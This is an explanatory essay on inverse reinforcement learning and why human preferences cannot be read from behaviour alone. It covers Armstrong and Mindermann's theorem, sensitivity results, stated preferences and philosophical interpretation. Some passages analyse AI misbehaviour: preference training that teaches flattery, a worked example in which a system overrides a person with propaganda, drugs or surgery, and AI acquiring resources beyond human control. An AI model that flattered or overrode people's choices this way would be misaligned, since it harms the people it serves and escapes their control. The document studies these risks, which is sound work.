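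The Boltzmann assumption can be much less accurate and still meet the weaker standard. It leads to the right best policies as long as a best action is always the person's most likely one, whatever the other probabilities are. Suppose a man goes to his favourite of three cafés half the time, his least favourite 40% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The algorithm would correctly infer his favourite but rank his least favourite second, so an AI system would send him there whenever his favourite was closed.

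Assuming that people are always optimal tolerates no errors by either standard. The variant of Boltzmann rationality with a bonus for unpredictability falls between the two.

This result distinguishes noise from bias. Random errors don't make the inferred best policy wrong as long as the best action remains the most common. The smoker's bias violates this condition, because her most common action is the one she regrets. The theorem also can't help rule out anti-rational people, because it applies only to people whose most likely action is a best one.

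Preference training of language models usually relies on the Boltzmann formula too, so it can also allow for raters' random mistakes but not for a bias they share. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two answers 70% of the time, though the blunter one would serve them better. With β = 1, the fitted reward for the flattering answer is about 0.85 higher. More comparisons would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias, and training on this reward would teach the language model to flatter.

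### Small errors with large effects

Algorithms also need values for the discount γ and the probabilities P, and mistakes in these are harder to tolerate. Estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong γ or P can lead to a reward function whose optimal policies are wrong, but they presumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct result. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that there is no such guarantee, however small the error.

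For example, suppose that money is reward and a man has a discount factor γ of 0.9 per year. Borrowing 9,000 now and repaying 10,000 in a year is worth 9,000 − 0.9 × 10,000 = 0 to him, so he is indifferent to the loan. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.91 calculates that the loan costs him 100, and has to explain his indifference by inferring that he gets 100 worth of pleasure from borrowing. An AI system that believed this would take out loans for him and repay them the same day. A smaller error in γ would imply less of this imaginary pleasure, but a larger loan would make up the difference, so no error in γ is small enough to be safe if rewards can be any size.

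Wrong probabilities also lead to wrong inferences about preferences. Suppose a man is indifferent to betting 10,000 on a fair coin. An observer who thinks the man has a 51% chance of winning would calculate an average gain of 200 and infer that he dislikes gambling enough to offset it.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount factor γ or transition function P is even slightly wrong, none of the standard planners can guarantee an error below 0.5.

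Slight errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose a woman has a β of 1 and café A is worth 0.01 more to her than café B. She goes to A 50.25% of the time, but would go 49.75% of the time if B were worth 0.01 more. Underestimating how often she goes to A by half a percentage point would therefore reverse her inferred preference.

This mistake would reduce her reward by only 0.01 per visit. But Skalse and Abate's measure doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards, so reversing her preference between two nearly identical cafés counts as much as reversing her preference between life and death. This result is therefore less alarming than it sounds. The result about γ is harder to dismiss, because the imaginary pleasure grows with the size of the loan.

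One way to avoid such errors is to limit which reward functions the algorithm considers, for example by excluding those that reward borrowing. Skalse and Abate agree that this might work, but the person's real reward function has to be among those that remain. Choosing the limits therefore requires some knowledge of what people want.

### Do better models of people help?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a worst case. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which numbers are rewarding, with a high θ making high numbers rewarding. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001 they are enormously attracted to a tiny interval around one number, say 0.9. If they pick 0.9, an algorithm that doesn't model this exception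 infers a high θ, when the true value may be almost zero.

The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the algorithm's model of it. But the example works only because the data happens to fall exactly where the person's behaviour is unusual. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, which seems right.

Their main result is a limit on the expected error in the inferred parameter, θ̂:

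$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta - \theta)^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

D measures how far the assumed policy is from the person's real one, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c depends on how clearly θ affects behaviour. Halving D halves the upper bound on the squared error, so researchers have a reason to keep improving their models of people.

The result requires people's choices to respond to rewards in an orderly way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improved. Hong and colleagues consider this condition natural, but they also found a simple navigation task where it fails.

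Hong and colleagues' limit also applies when γ is slightly wrong. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, though the two seem to conflict, because Hong and colleagues make two assumptions that Skalse and Abate do not. They cap the size of rewards, which rules out arbitrarily large loans, and they assume that the data determines a single reward function, which Skalse and Abate say is rarely true.

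The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose there are five possible actions, no reward is larger than 1, and the algorithm uses a γ of 0.91 instead of 0.9. Hong and colleagues' formula then guarantees only that D is below about 11. If θ lies between 0 and 1, the squared error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee adds no information unless c is above 22.

The errors in their experiments were much less worrying. In one set of simulations, people crossed a grid to reach a goal of unknown value, and could stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some were short-sighted, and others underestimated the chance of slipping off course. The error in the inferred value of the goal rose gradually with the error in the model.

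Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect play incorrectly inferred where they were trying to land. Its estimates improved as its model of the players' behavior became more accurate.

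This is encouraging, but the algorithm had an easy task. It assumed that the players wanted to land on the pad, so it had to infer only the pad's position. It could not have concluded that they enjoyed crashing, whereas an algorithm that considered every reward function could. The experiment is good evidence that better models of people help an observer who already knows roughly what those people are trying to do, but it doesn't show that they help an observer who has no idea.

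### People who are still learning

Even an accurate model of someone's mistakes can go out of date as the person improves. Hong and colleagues simulated this in Lunar Lander with players at different stages of training, and again found that smaller errors in the model of the player led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. More recently, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* made the weaker assumption that people become good at what they do, rather than that they already are. One version assumes that the person's average regret falls towards zero, and the other that their policy approaches a Boltzmann-rational one. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and shows that for others no guarantee is possible.

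The assumption that people learn to overcome their mistakes suits someone who has just started playing Lunar Lander, since crashing gives quick and obvious feedback. But it fails for a woman who has smoked for 20 years and still wants to quit. She has had thousands of chances to learn, so an algorithm based on this assumption would infer that she smokes because she wants to.

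## Evidence beyond choices: what people say and how their minds work

The woman who has smoked for 20 years could tell the algorithm that she wants to quit, and most of us would believe her. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem knows what people would do in every situation, but we could also listen to how people explain themselves and examine their brains. If we can learn what a person wants from either kind of evidence, the theorem matters much less.

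### Taking people at their word

One commenter in the debate over Occam's razor objected that an explanation of the man on the sofa also has to fit what he tells us. He says that he would be exercising if he were more rational, and he would say that he has preferences. This seems to rule out the zero reward, under which he wants nothing, and the reward for following his own policy, under which he never makes a mistake.

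Armstrong replies that talking is part of people's behavior. The policy π already includes every sentence the man would say, so every compatible pair already accounts for his statements. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody would treat as reliable. An observer can likewise hold that the man is fully rational and talks about exercise because he likes talking about it.

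The anti-rational reading also remains possible, because it reverses what he says along with everything else he does. Suppose he cares about honesty, so saying something true about himself is worth 1 to him and saying something false is worth 0. He can say either "I'd rather be exercising" or "I'd rather be watching television".

| | Intended pair | Negative of the intended pair |
|---|---|---|
| What he really prefers | Exercise | Television |
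| Value to him of saying "exercising" | 1 | −1 |
| Value to him of saying "watching television" | 0 | 0 |
| How he chooses a sentence | Takes the better one | Takes the worse one |
| What he says | "I'd rather be exercising" | "I'd rather be exercising" |

In the right-hand column, he still prefers the true sentence to the false one, but he never manages to say it. If we asked whether he was sure, he would say yes for the same reason.

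To learn anything from his words, the observer has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. With that assumption, 21 sentences could settle whether he is defeating his own goals in each of 21 domains of his life. By comparison, assuming that he is right in at least 19 of those domains leaves 232 readings and no way to tell where his mistakes are.

People aren't always sincere about what they want. Alice, the poker player who may want Bob's money or may want to flatter him by losing, has good reasons to lie about both her attraction and her strategy. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* points out that admitting a desire can make it impossible to satisfy. Her play on other hands may not reveal her preference either. She might have played hard all evening to win money, or because Bob would enjoy a final victory more against a worthy opponent. A reader adds that Alice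 may not know what she wants, and that if she ends up with Bob, she will decide afterwards that she wanted him all along.

We could trust what people say only when the circumstances are favourable. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests giving more credence to someone sober and relaxed who is confiding in a computer than to an insecure employee on stage in front of the whole office. This is sensible, but as the post acknowledges, we would choose those circumstances using introspection and our own ideas about people.

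Even sincere statements can conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of choices such as one between a guaranteed million and a gamble on five million. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An observer who believed everything they said would still have to decide whether to use what they said before the argument or after it.

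### Approving of one thing and doing another

Sammy Martin, a commenter on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The man watches television, but he might approve if an AI system proposed a run. His preferences are presumably the same in both cases, so any difference must come from a bias in his actions or his approval. Martin thinks approval is often less biased, or at least biased differently. For example, people discount the future more steeply when they act than when they say what they want.

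Comparing the man's choices with what he approves of shows how far apart they are, but not which to trust. When he decides what to do, television comes out 0.1 ahead, because he counts the benefits of exercise at 30%. Suppose that when he approves or disapproves, exercise comes out 0.6 ahead. The whole difference of 0.7 might be due to impatience, which would mean he really prefers exercise, but it might just as well be due to wanting to seem like someone who exercises when he really prefers television. Martin accepts that somebody would still have to tell the system what counts as a bias, but hopes they would have to tell it much less.

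Preference training of AI systems relies on what people say they prefer, so it faces the same question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that learning a person's reward function this way requires a model of how people form the preferences they express. Most researchers try to fit the model to people, but this team tested whether they could influence people to express preferences that fit a chosen model. If that works, it should reduce errors from a wrong model, but it can't show that the chosen model describes what people want, because people can learn to follow a rule for answering questions whether or not it reflects their goals.

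### Everything people have written

Psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias contain far more about human preferences than any one person could say. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which an AI system could use all of this writing after seeing a few labelled examples, such as an instance of the anchoring bias marked as a bias. The system would learn roughly what a preference is from these examples, even though they contain little information. It could then read the rest of the literature as we do, recognising lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

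In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise. He argues that the anchoring bias, which makes people offer more for a keyboard after thinking of a high number, is formally very similar to a taste and less similar to other biases, such as hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. A system might learn to sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes on everything else. A psychology paper wouldn't help, because the system would learn only that a person wrote those words.

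Armstrong illustrates this with a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn anything about human preferences from this remark, a reader has to judge whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had seen of war, and how much he was exaggerating. These judgments require an understanding of people, which the system was supposed to get from reading.

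Language models have improved greatly since 2020 and now label everyday examples of biases and preferences much as people do. This supports the optimistic scenario, at least for familiar cases. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models are only predicting what people would call a bias. Somebody still has to decide that an AI system should treat those labels as correct, and that decision is a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one.

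### Two programs for Alice

The theorem leaves more room for evidence about how the mind works, because it assumes that the observer knows only the policy. Two minds can have the same policy but arrive at it in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two programs that Alice might be running when she decides whether to call or fold.

The card program calculates Alice's chance of winning from the cards. Bob could be holding any of 990 two-card hands, and only one of them, a pair of tens, beats her full house, so her chance is about 99.9%. The program calls if the chance is above 50%. The Bob program estimates her chance from how Bob is behaving and calls if it is below 50%. He has been betting confidently, so suppose the estimate is 30%. Both programs call, but Alice seems to want the money if she runs the card program, and seems to want Bob to win if she runs the Bob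 program.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* combines the two estimates in a single program:

$$P_{\text{win}} = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_2$$

Here h₁ is the estimate from the cards, h₂ is the estimate from Bob's behaviour, and a is the weight Alice gives to the cards.

| Rule | Alice trusts only the cards (a = 1) | Alice trusts only Bob's behaviour (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Call if the chance of winning is above 50% | Calls | Folds |
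| Call if the chance of winning is below 50% | Folds | Calls |

With estimates of 99.9% and 30%, Alice calls whenever a is above about 0.29 if she wants to win, and whenever it is below that if she wants to lose. We can therefore learn nothing about her goal from seeing her call unless we know a. Anyone who could read the program would see both a and the rule.

However, this depends on the variable names. If we replaced every name in the Bob program with a random string, we could still see that it computes a number, that the number falls as Bob looks more confident, and that Alice calls if it is below 0.5. But we knew only from the name "P_win" that the number was her chance of winning. It could instead be her chance of losing, if she thinks Bob is a bluffer whose hand is weaker the more confident he looks. She would then be calling because she expects to win, so the same program would fit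 the opposite goal.

Knowing what the number means still isn't quite enough to infer what Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's reading of the code also depends on their assumption that she is rational given her estimate of Bob's hand. Suppose we are certain that the card program computes her chance of winning. It calls when that chance is high, so if she does what serves her goal, she wants to win. But an anti-rational Alice who wanted to lose would run exactly the same program. The program doesn't specify her goal, so we infer it from the direction of an inequality.

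### Checking a variable against the world

We can often find out what a belief is about by comparing it with the facts. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong proposes testing how well an internal variable correlates with what it supposedly represents. The philosopher John Searle denied that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Armstrong thinks the problem is that the thermostat's internal variables correlate poorly with temperature.

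Alice's number would be easy to test over many hands. If it tends to be high when she would win at a showdown, it represents her chance of winning, and if it tends to be high when she would lose, her chance of losing. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* also suggests watching how the number changes as she learns. If she revises it in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is probably an estimate of how their hands compare.

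The test is harder to apply to someone with inaccurate beliefs. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives a one-word clue and Alice guesses which card he means. Suppose the cards are "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice", and his clue is "Aquatic". Alice's program picks the card closest to the clue on its map of Bob's associations. The map is wrong, so she picks "New York", and each round of learning makes the map less accurate. She could be trying to win with a terrible map of Bob's mind, or trying to lose with a decent map of what he doesn't mean.

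*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* would look at the rest of Alice's program. If the map belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it makes sense to say she is trying to understand him and failing. This is convincing because the larger model works well enough for us to recognise it as a model of Bob. If every part were as bad as the map, we would have no reason to call it one.

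Goals are harder to check than beliefs, since no fact about the world makes a goal accurate. We could compare a person's supposed goal with the results they bring about, but that assumes they are fairly competent. We could also compare it with what pleases them, but then we would need to know which of their internal states is pleasure and whether they want pleasure.

### Would a perfect model of the brain help?

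In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that takes in the state of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

Armstrong answered with a follow-up, also called *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Black-box knowledge covers an agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the behaviour, including its parts and how they connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Byrnes's guess was right, because his perfect brain model would be a white box without labels.

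Labelling parts of an agent as beliefs or preferences is easier than justifying the labels. Suppose an agent has two parts that receive information and feed into a third, which chooses actions. We might label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", but the diagram looks the same if we swap the labels. We could also draw the boundaries elsewhere, shrinking beliefs and preferences to wires that pass information along and counting everything else as the action selector. Armstrong notes that this is almost exactly the indifferent planner, which returns the same policy whatever the reward. If we instead expand "preferences" to include nearly the whole agent, we get the greedy planner and its negative.

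Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about what the labels mean. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. That would let us tell which of two parts holds the beliefs, but not whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it, because a preference and its negative change at the same speed. Another, that red faces and shouting indicate anger, is more useful for this. If people get angry when something thwarts them, a man who turns red and shouts when his train is cancelled probably wanted to catch it.

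A reader objects that dividing an agent into parts can be worthwhile for prediction alone. For example, ice hockey teams switch ends for the second period. If we describe a team as wanting to put the puck in the other side's net, we only have to change which net that is, whereas a list of the players' movements would need rewriting. This is a good reason to expect something like goals to be useful to an AI system. But if we described the players as hating scoring and always failing to avoid it, we would need to make only the same small change. Armstrong replies that a division may be simple for people but not for an AI system, though he agrees that this is worth testing.

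Another reader doubts that preferences are part of the algorithm at all, and suggests that observers might instead calculate them from its parameters. Armstrong largely agrees, since he regards preferences as an interpretation. On that view, the labels on even a perfectly labelled brain would reflect a decision by whoever labelled it, and their quality would depend on what we wanted to use them for.

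### Building preferences from mental models

Armstrong has a research agenda for making that decision well. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of IRL in which the AI system does most of the inferring and people build in the right assumptions and definitions.

Its basic unit is a partial preference. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong explains that people often imagine a situation and label something in it as better or worse, and the situation and label together make one partial preference. For example, the man on the sofa might picture himself at the gym and think that would be better. Armstrong acknowledges that counting this as something the man really wants is a normative assumption. The assumption avoids the theorem because two people with the same policy can imagine different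 things.

An AI system would collect many partial preferences, partly by asking hypothetical questions, which have to be short because a long conversation might create the preferences it was meant to discover. The system would weight each partial preference by its strength, generalise them to new situations and add them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, which can change the weights. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the system would sort all these preferences by level and combine them from the top down, eventually producing a utility function over entire histories of the world.

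Suppose the man's wish to exercise has a weight of 2 and his wish to stay on the sofa has a weight of 3. Added up, they favour the sofa. If he also wishes he cared less about comfort, and this halves the weight of his wish to stay on the sofa to 1.5, they favour exercise. Much therefore depends on how much weight higher-level preferences like this one get. Armstrong expects there to be many acceptable ways of combining preferences and hopes that the choice won't matter much. When he published the agenda, he put the chance that this route would lead to a safe AI system at 10% or more.

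A critic who commented on *Figuring out what Alice wants* was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other, but thought neuroscience was a long way from being able to find these mental models in a brain. One problem is deciding whose preference a label describes. When a woman imagines her husband enjoying a football match, the match is labelled as good in her mental model of him, but that is his preference, and she may find football dull. Armstrong conceded that he had been a bit glib about the neuroscience, but remained fairly sure that it could eventually show, for example, that people are being truthful when they call the anchoring bias a bias.

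We would also have to work out which label means "better", since a brain doesn't contain the English word. Suppose a scanner found two patterns of activity, X and Y, and each outcome the man imagined came with one or the other. Suppose also that he generally pursued the outcomes that came with X. The natural conclusion that X means "better" assumes that he tends to pursue what he judges to be better.

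Even so, such a discovery would be very valuable. Without it, there are about two million possible readings of the man's 21 domains. If his brain used the same two patterns for food, friendship and everything else, only two readings would remain, one in which X means "better" and one in which Y does. We could then choose between them by assuming that he does what he judges better in most domains. We could also identify his mistakes. If X meant "better", and the gym came with X and the sofa with Y, we could conclude that tonight he is failing to do what he thinks best. Whether brains work like this is an empirical question, and in Armstrong's pessimistic scenario they don't.

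### Looking for goals inside AI systems

AI models are easier to study than brains because researchers can read and change every number in them. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, a researcher described building toy models that display long-term goals, to study how such goals work. The researcher worried that an AI system with a long-term goal would benefit from acquiring more resources, and that people might then lose control of it.

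Researchers can also change a model directly, which allows an experiment that is impossible with people. Suppose a toy model stores its goal in one place. Researchers could replace the stored goal R with another goal R′ and observe the new policy, p(R′). If the behaviour changed, they could rule out the indifferent planner, which would behave the same under either goal.

But no number of such changes would show whether the stored numbers are rewards or costs. If we call them costs and negate the planner, the predictions are the same for every replacement.

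Researchers who train a toy model to reach a certain square know from the training that its goal is to reach the square, not avoid it. They can't rely on the training with a system that may have picked up a goal nobody intended. They would have to treat whatever its stored numbers make it do as its goal, which assumes that the system is competent at pursuing it.

This assumption is safe if the purpose is to prevent an AI system from doing harm, because a system that skilfully acquires resources is equally dangerous whether it wants them or is trying and failing to avoid them. When the purpose is to help people, the same assumption would lead us to mistake whatever makes the smoker light another cigarette for her goal.

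## Where a prior over human minds comes from, and what it decides

Most people would say that the smoker wants to quit and that her craving gets in the way. They can say this because they already have beliefs about what people want and how cravings work. Statisticians call beliefs held before seeing the evidence a prior. A prior usually matters less as evidence accumulates. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will agree after a few thousand tosses. But two people who disagree about which planner and reward function produced someone's behaviour may never agree, however much of that behaviour they observe.

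### Odds that never move

Suppose two pairs, (p₁, R₁) and (p₂, R₂), are both compatible with a person's policy π. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after an observer has seen the whole policy:

$$\frac{P(p_1,R_1 \mid \pi)}{P(p_2,R_2 \mid \pi)} = \frac{P(\pi \mid p_1,R_1)}{P(\pi \mid p_2,R_2)} \times \frac{P(p_1,R_1)}{P(p_2,R_2)}$$

Each pair produces π with certainty, so the first fraction on the right is 1. An observer who starts with odds of 99 to 1 therefore ends with the same odds.

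*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a rival to general relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could change the odds between the two theories, but physicists needn't care because both give the same predictions. The odds between two reward functions matter because an AI system that maximises one may act very differently from a system that maximises the other. A commenter on the essay notes that the odds on the angels would also matter to anyone who cared about angels. Such a person might act differently depending on whether they believed in them, and would give something up to stop others from tampering with their prior.

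An observer who doesn't know the whole policy can still learn something by experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers AI systems that infer the preferences of users with biases such as confirmation bias. It proves that if the bias distorts a user's actions in a fixed way, biased and unbiased users in different environments can remain indistinguishable however long the system watches them. If the bias depends on what the user believes, the system can tell them apart by intervening. But an intervention only reveals more of π, so it can't distinguish pairs that agree on all of π.

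### When a small probability is harmless

The prior doesn't have to be very accurate to deal with the reversed reward function. Suppose an AI system gives a probability of 99% to the intended reward R and 1% to its negative. The average of the two is

$$0.99R - 0.01R = 0.98R$$

This ranks every action in the same order as R, so the system acts as it would if it were certain of R. The same is true for any probability below 50%.

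Other wrong reward functions don't cancel out as neatly. Suppose the system gives a 1% probability to the man on the sofa wanting as many spoons in his house as possible, with a reward of 1 per spoon. Getting him to exercise instead of watching television would be worth 0.6 to him. Spoons are cheap, and buying him a thousand would be worth 10 on average, so the system buys the spoons.

A man who wanted only spoons would act the same way whether each was worth 1 to him or a thousandth of that, so his behaviour can't settle an objection that a desire for spoons should count for less. The prior therefore has to include an exchange rate between the possible reward functions as well as a probability for each.

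### An AI system that can change what people do

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper applies this to an AI system that can influence the person it serves. The system decides once whether to leave the person alone, so that they follow their usual policy, or to override them with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. After an override, the person does whatever best serves a new reward function Rᵃ, which the system chooses.

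An overridden man may still want what he always wanted, with the override preventing him from pursuing it. Or he may be as rational as ever, but want R if the system leaves him alone and Rᵃ if it doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann call the reward function in this second interpretation twisted. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour before and after the override, so their relative odds depend entirely on the prior. The same doubt arises about Armstrong's three-button agent when an outsider presses X.

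Let ε be the probability of the twisted reward. If the man is rational when left alone, leaving him alone is worth V*_R. Overriding him is worth, on average,

$$\epsilon\, V^{*}_{R^a} + (1-\epsilon)\, V^{\pi^a}_{R}$$

where πᵃ is what he does after the override. Suppose that he gets 10 if left alone. After the override, he gets 8 by his old values and 100 by the new ones, and ε is 5%. The override is then worth

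$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 8 = 12.6$$

So the system overrides him, although it is 95% sure that this makes him worse off. With these values, any ε above about 2.2% is enough. Because the system chooses Rᵃ, it can look for a reward function that is even easier to satisfy. If it finds one worth 1,000, an ε of about 0.2% is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a tiny probability that God exists.

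A prior that gave the twisted reward zero probability would prevent this. But it would also imply that outside influences never change what a person wants, and experiences such as falling in love or going to university seem to change it. A less drastic prior would make Rᵃ less probable the easier it is to satisfy. The probability would have to fall about as fast as the value rose, which is a strange belief about people but perhaps a good rule for a machine. Capping the value of every reward function would also help if the cap were low enough.

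Even a system that has a man's exact reward function may have a reason to override him. The man who eats lunch and watches television earns 1.4 a day out of a possible 2. If the system overrode him to maximize his own reward function, he would exercise every evening and get all 2. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from anyone irrational. They add that their model doesn't yet include mental integrity, self-determination, or similar ideas. The model's intended reward doesn't depend on whether the person has been overridden. If this man valued running his own life at more than 0.6 a day, and the reward function included that, the system would leave him alone.

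A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee every morning. An AI system decides that she would rather not but can't wake up without it, which could well be true. But the system could equally decide that she wants heroin and is mistaken in not taking it, since if she tried it she would be happy and would behave like someone who wanted it. Giving her a first dose would then correct a mistake, whereas under the ordinary interpretation it would override her preference. Both interpretations predict that she will refuse heroin today and seek it out if she ever tries it. A useful prior has to distinguish them while allowing that the coffee might be a mistake.

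### Charity, humanity and a saucer of mud

Philosophers studied how to interpret strangers before anyone wanted a machine to do it. Donald Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should treat a stranger as mostly right and mostly reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. In *Mental Events* (1970), he describes looking for an account on which the stranger is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". He thought we can't make sense of anything people say or do unless we assume they are mostly right, so he didn't regard charity as a kindness.

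Charity excludes the negative of the intended pair, since a lover of the good doesn't want to starve. It also excludes the zero reward. But it can credit people with knowledge they don't have. In an example from Richard Grandy's *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man he can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only guest who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Under charity, Paul would be talking about the man in the garden, because that makes his statement true. But Paul is clearly talking about the man in front of him, and he is wrong.

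Grandy's alternative, the principle of humanity, assumes that a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances are connected much as ours would be. We would have made Paul's mistake too. The principle of humanity is therefore better than charity for interpreting the man in the cabin who presses the left switch. If the two switches are wired the opposite way from those in most cabins, he has probably mixed them up, as we would. The principle also allows an interpreter to recognise the temptation to spend an evening on the sofa, at least if the interpreter has felt it.

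Lewis combined similar ideas in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which is an assumption about the planner. Another is that Karl should believe and want what someone with his life history ought to, which limits the reward function as well.

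Without the second constraint, the first allows almost any goal. Suppose Karl orders soup in a café. He may want soup, or he may want a saucer of mud and believe that asking for soup is the way to get one. Either account gives him a good reason to order. Elizabeth Anscombe used the saucer of mud in *Intention* (1957) as an example of something that makes no sense to want for its own sake, and under Lewis's constraint we shouldn't attribute such a desire to Karl without a special reason. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis adds that we should presume people want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, in that case, a life lasting an even number of weeks.

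Evidence can overturn these presumptions, and sometimes it should, because some people do crave soil. In parts of Africa, many pregnant women buy clay to eat. An AI system with a simple rule against wanting mud would misread their preferences. Lewis's principle can accommodate them, since the interpreter considers what someone with their life history would want, but the interpreter has to know enough about that history.

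Robert Williams develops Lewis's approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He distinguishes structural rationality, which is coherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding well to the reasons one has. In his view, the correct interpretation of a person makes them as substantively rational as possible. In the heroin case, this sensibly favors the ordinary interpretation over the one in which the woman secretly wants the drug, because anyone who knows what she knows about addiction has good reasons to refuse it.

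Williams's idea is less helpful with the smoker. She may want to be healthy and be failing at it, or she may enjoy smoking and be getting what she wants. The first interpretation gives her a more sensible goal, and the second makes her better at achieving her goal. Choosing between them requires weighing how sensible her goal is against how well she pursues it, and "as rational as possible" doesn't specify how to do that.

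For Lewis and Williams, these constraints are part of what it is to want something, so someone who left them out would misunderstand wanting. Armstrong treats them as the interpreter's choices. On either view, a programmer would have to put them into an AI system, because the system couldn't get them from Karl's behaviour.

### How people read goals

Philosophers describe how an interpreter ought to proceed, while psychologists have investigated how people actually interpret behavior, which they start doing early in life. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the small circle made its old jump than when it went straight to its goal,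 although the straight path was new. Infants who had first seen the circle make the same jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference.

Psychologists take longer looking as evidence of surprise. If they are right, the infants in the first group expected the circle to take the shortest available route. That expectation is a rationality assumption, and it includes the sign of the preference, because the infants took the place the circle moved towards as its goal and not as something it was failing to avoid. The habit of attributing goals is so strong that it extends to a cartoon circle, which doesn't want anything, so people's agreement about a goal doesn't prove that the goal exists.

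Psychologists often describe the adult version of this habit as Bayesian inverse planning. According to *AutoToM* (2025), the observer has a model of how beliefs and goals lead to actions, and runs it backwards to find the beliefs and goals that could have led to the observed actions. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct test by Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices that someone had made among groups of candies, where the chosen group always included a candy X. They ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. Other participants did the same with electric shocks.

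Suppose each candy is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 to the chooser, who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. A rational observer who sees the chooser pick candy X over one other candy should be 69% sure that X is worth 2. If the chooser gives up two candies to get X, the figure rises to 73%. Suppose instead that the items are shocks, each equally likely to be worth 0 or −2. If the chooser takes shock X instead of one other shock, the observer should be 69% sure that X is worth 0. If the chooser takes X to avoid two shocks, the figure falls to 62%, because almost anyone would rather have one shock than two.

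People's rankings closely matched calculations like this. For candies, their correlation with two such models was 0.98. For shocks, it was 0.90 with one model and 0.93 with the other. But the participants knew from the start that candies are nice and shocks are not. The experiment supports the idea that people infer the strength of a preference almost as a rational observer would, provided they already know whether the thing is liked or disliked.

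The people they observe are much less rational than this. Liu and colleagues compared people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems with the option that pays more on average, and found a correlation of only 0.48. They also cite a study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were. So the prior that people share seems to consistently underestimate how often people make mistakes. An AI system that adopted it would interpret some mistakes as preferences.

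The prior people use to read each other also works best among people who are alike. Evans and colleagues judged their algorithm against human judgements because they assumed that people are experts at reading each other in simple, familiar situations. A reader of Armstrong's essay says that people read each other's intentions successfully in most of daily life, except in scams and quarrels. Another replies that this is only because we mostly deal with people like ourselves, and that interactions between random people would be mostly puzzling. That reply probably underestimates how well strangers would understand everyday behaviour such as eating lunch, but it may well be right about religious behaviour.

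### What evolution and limited brains suggest

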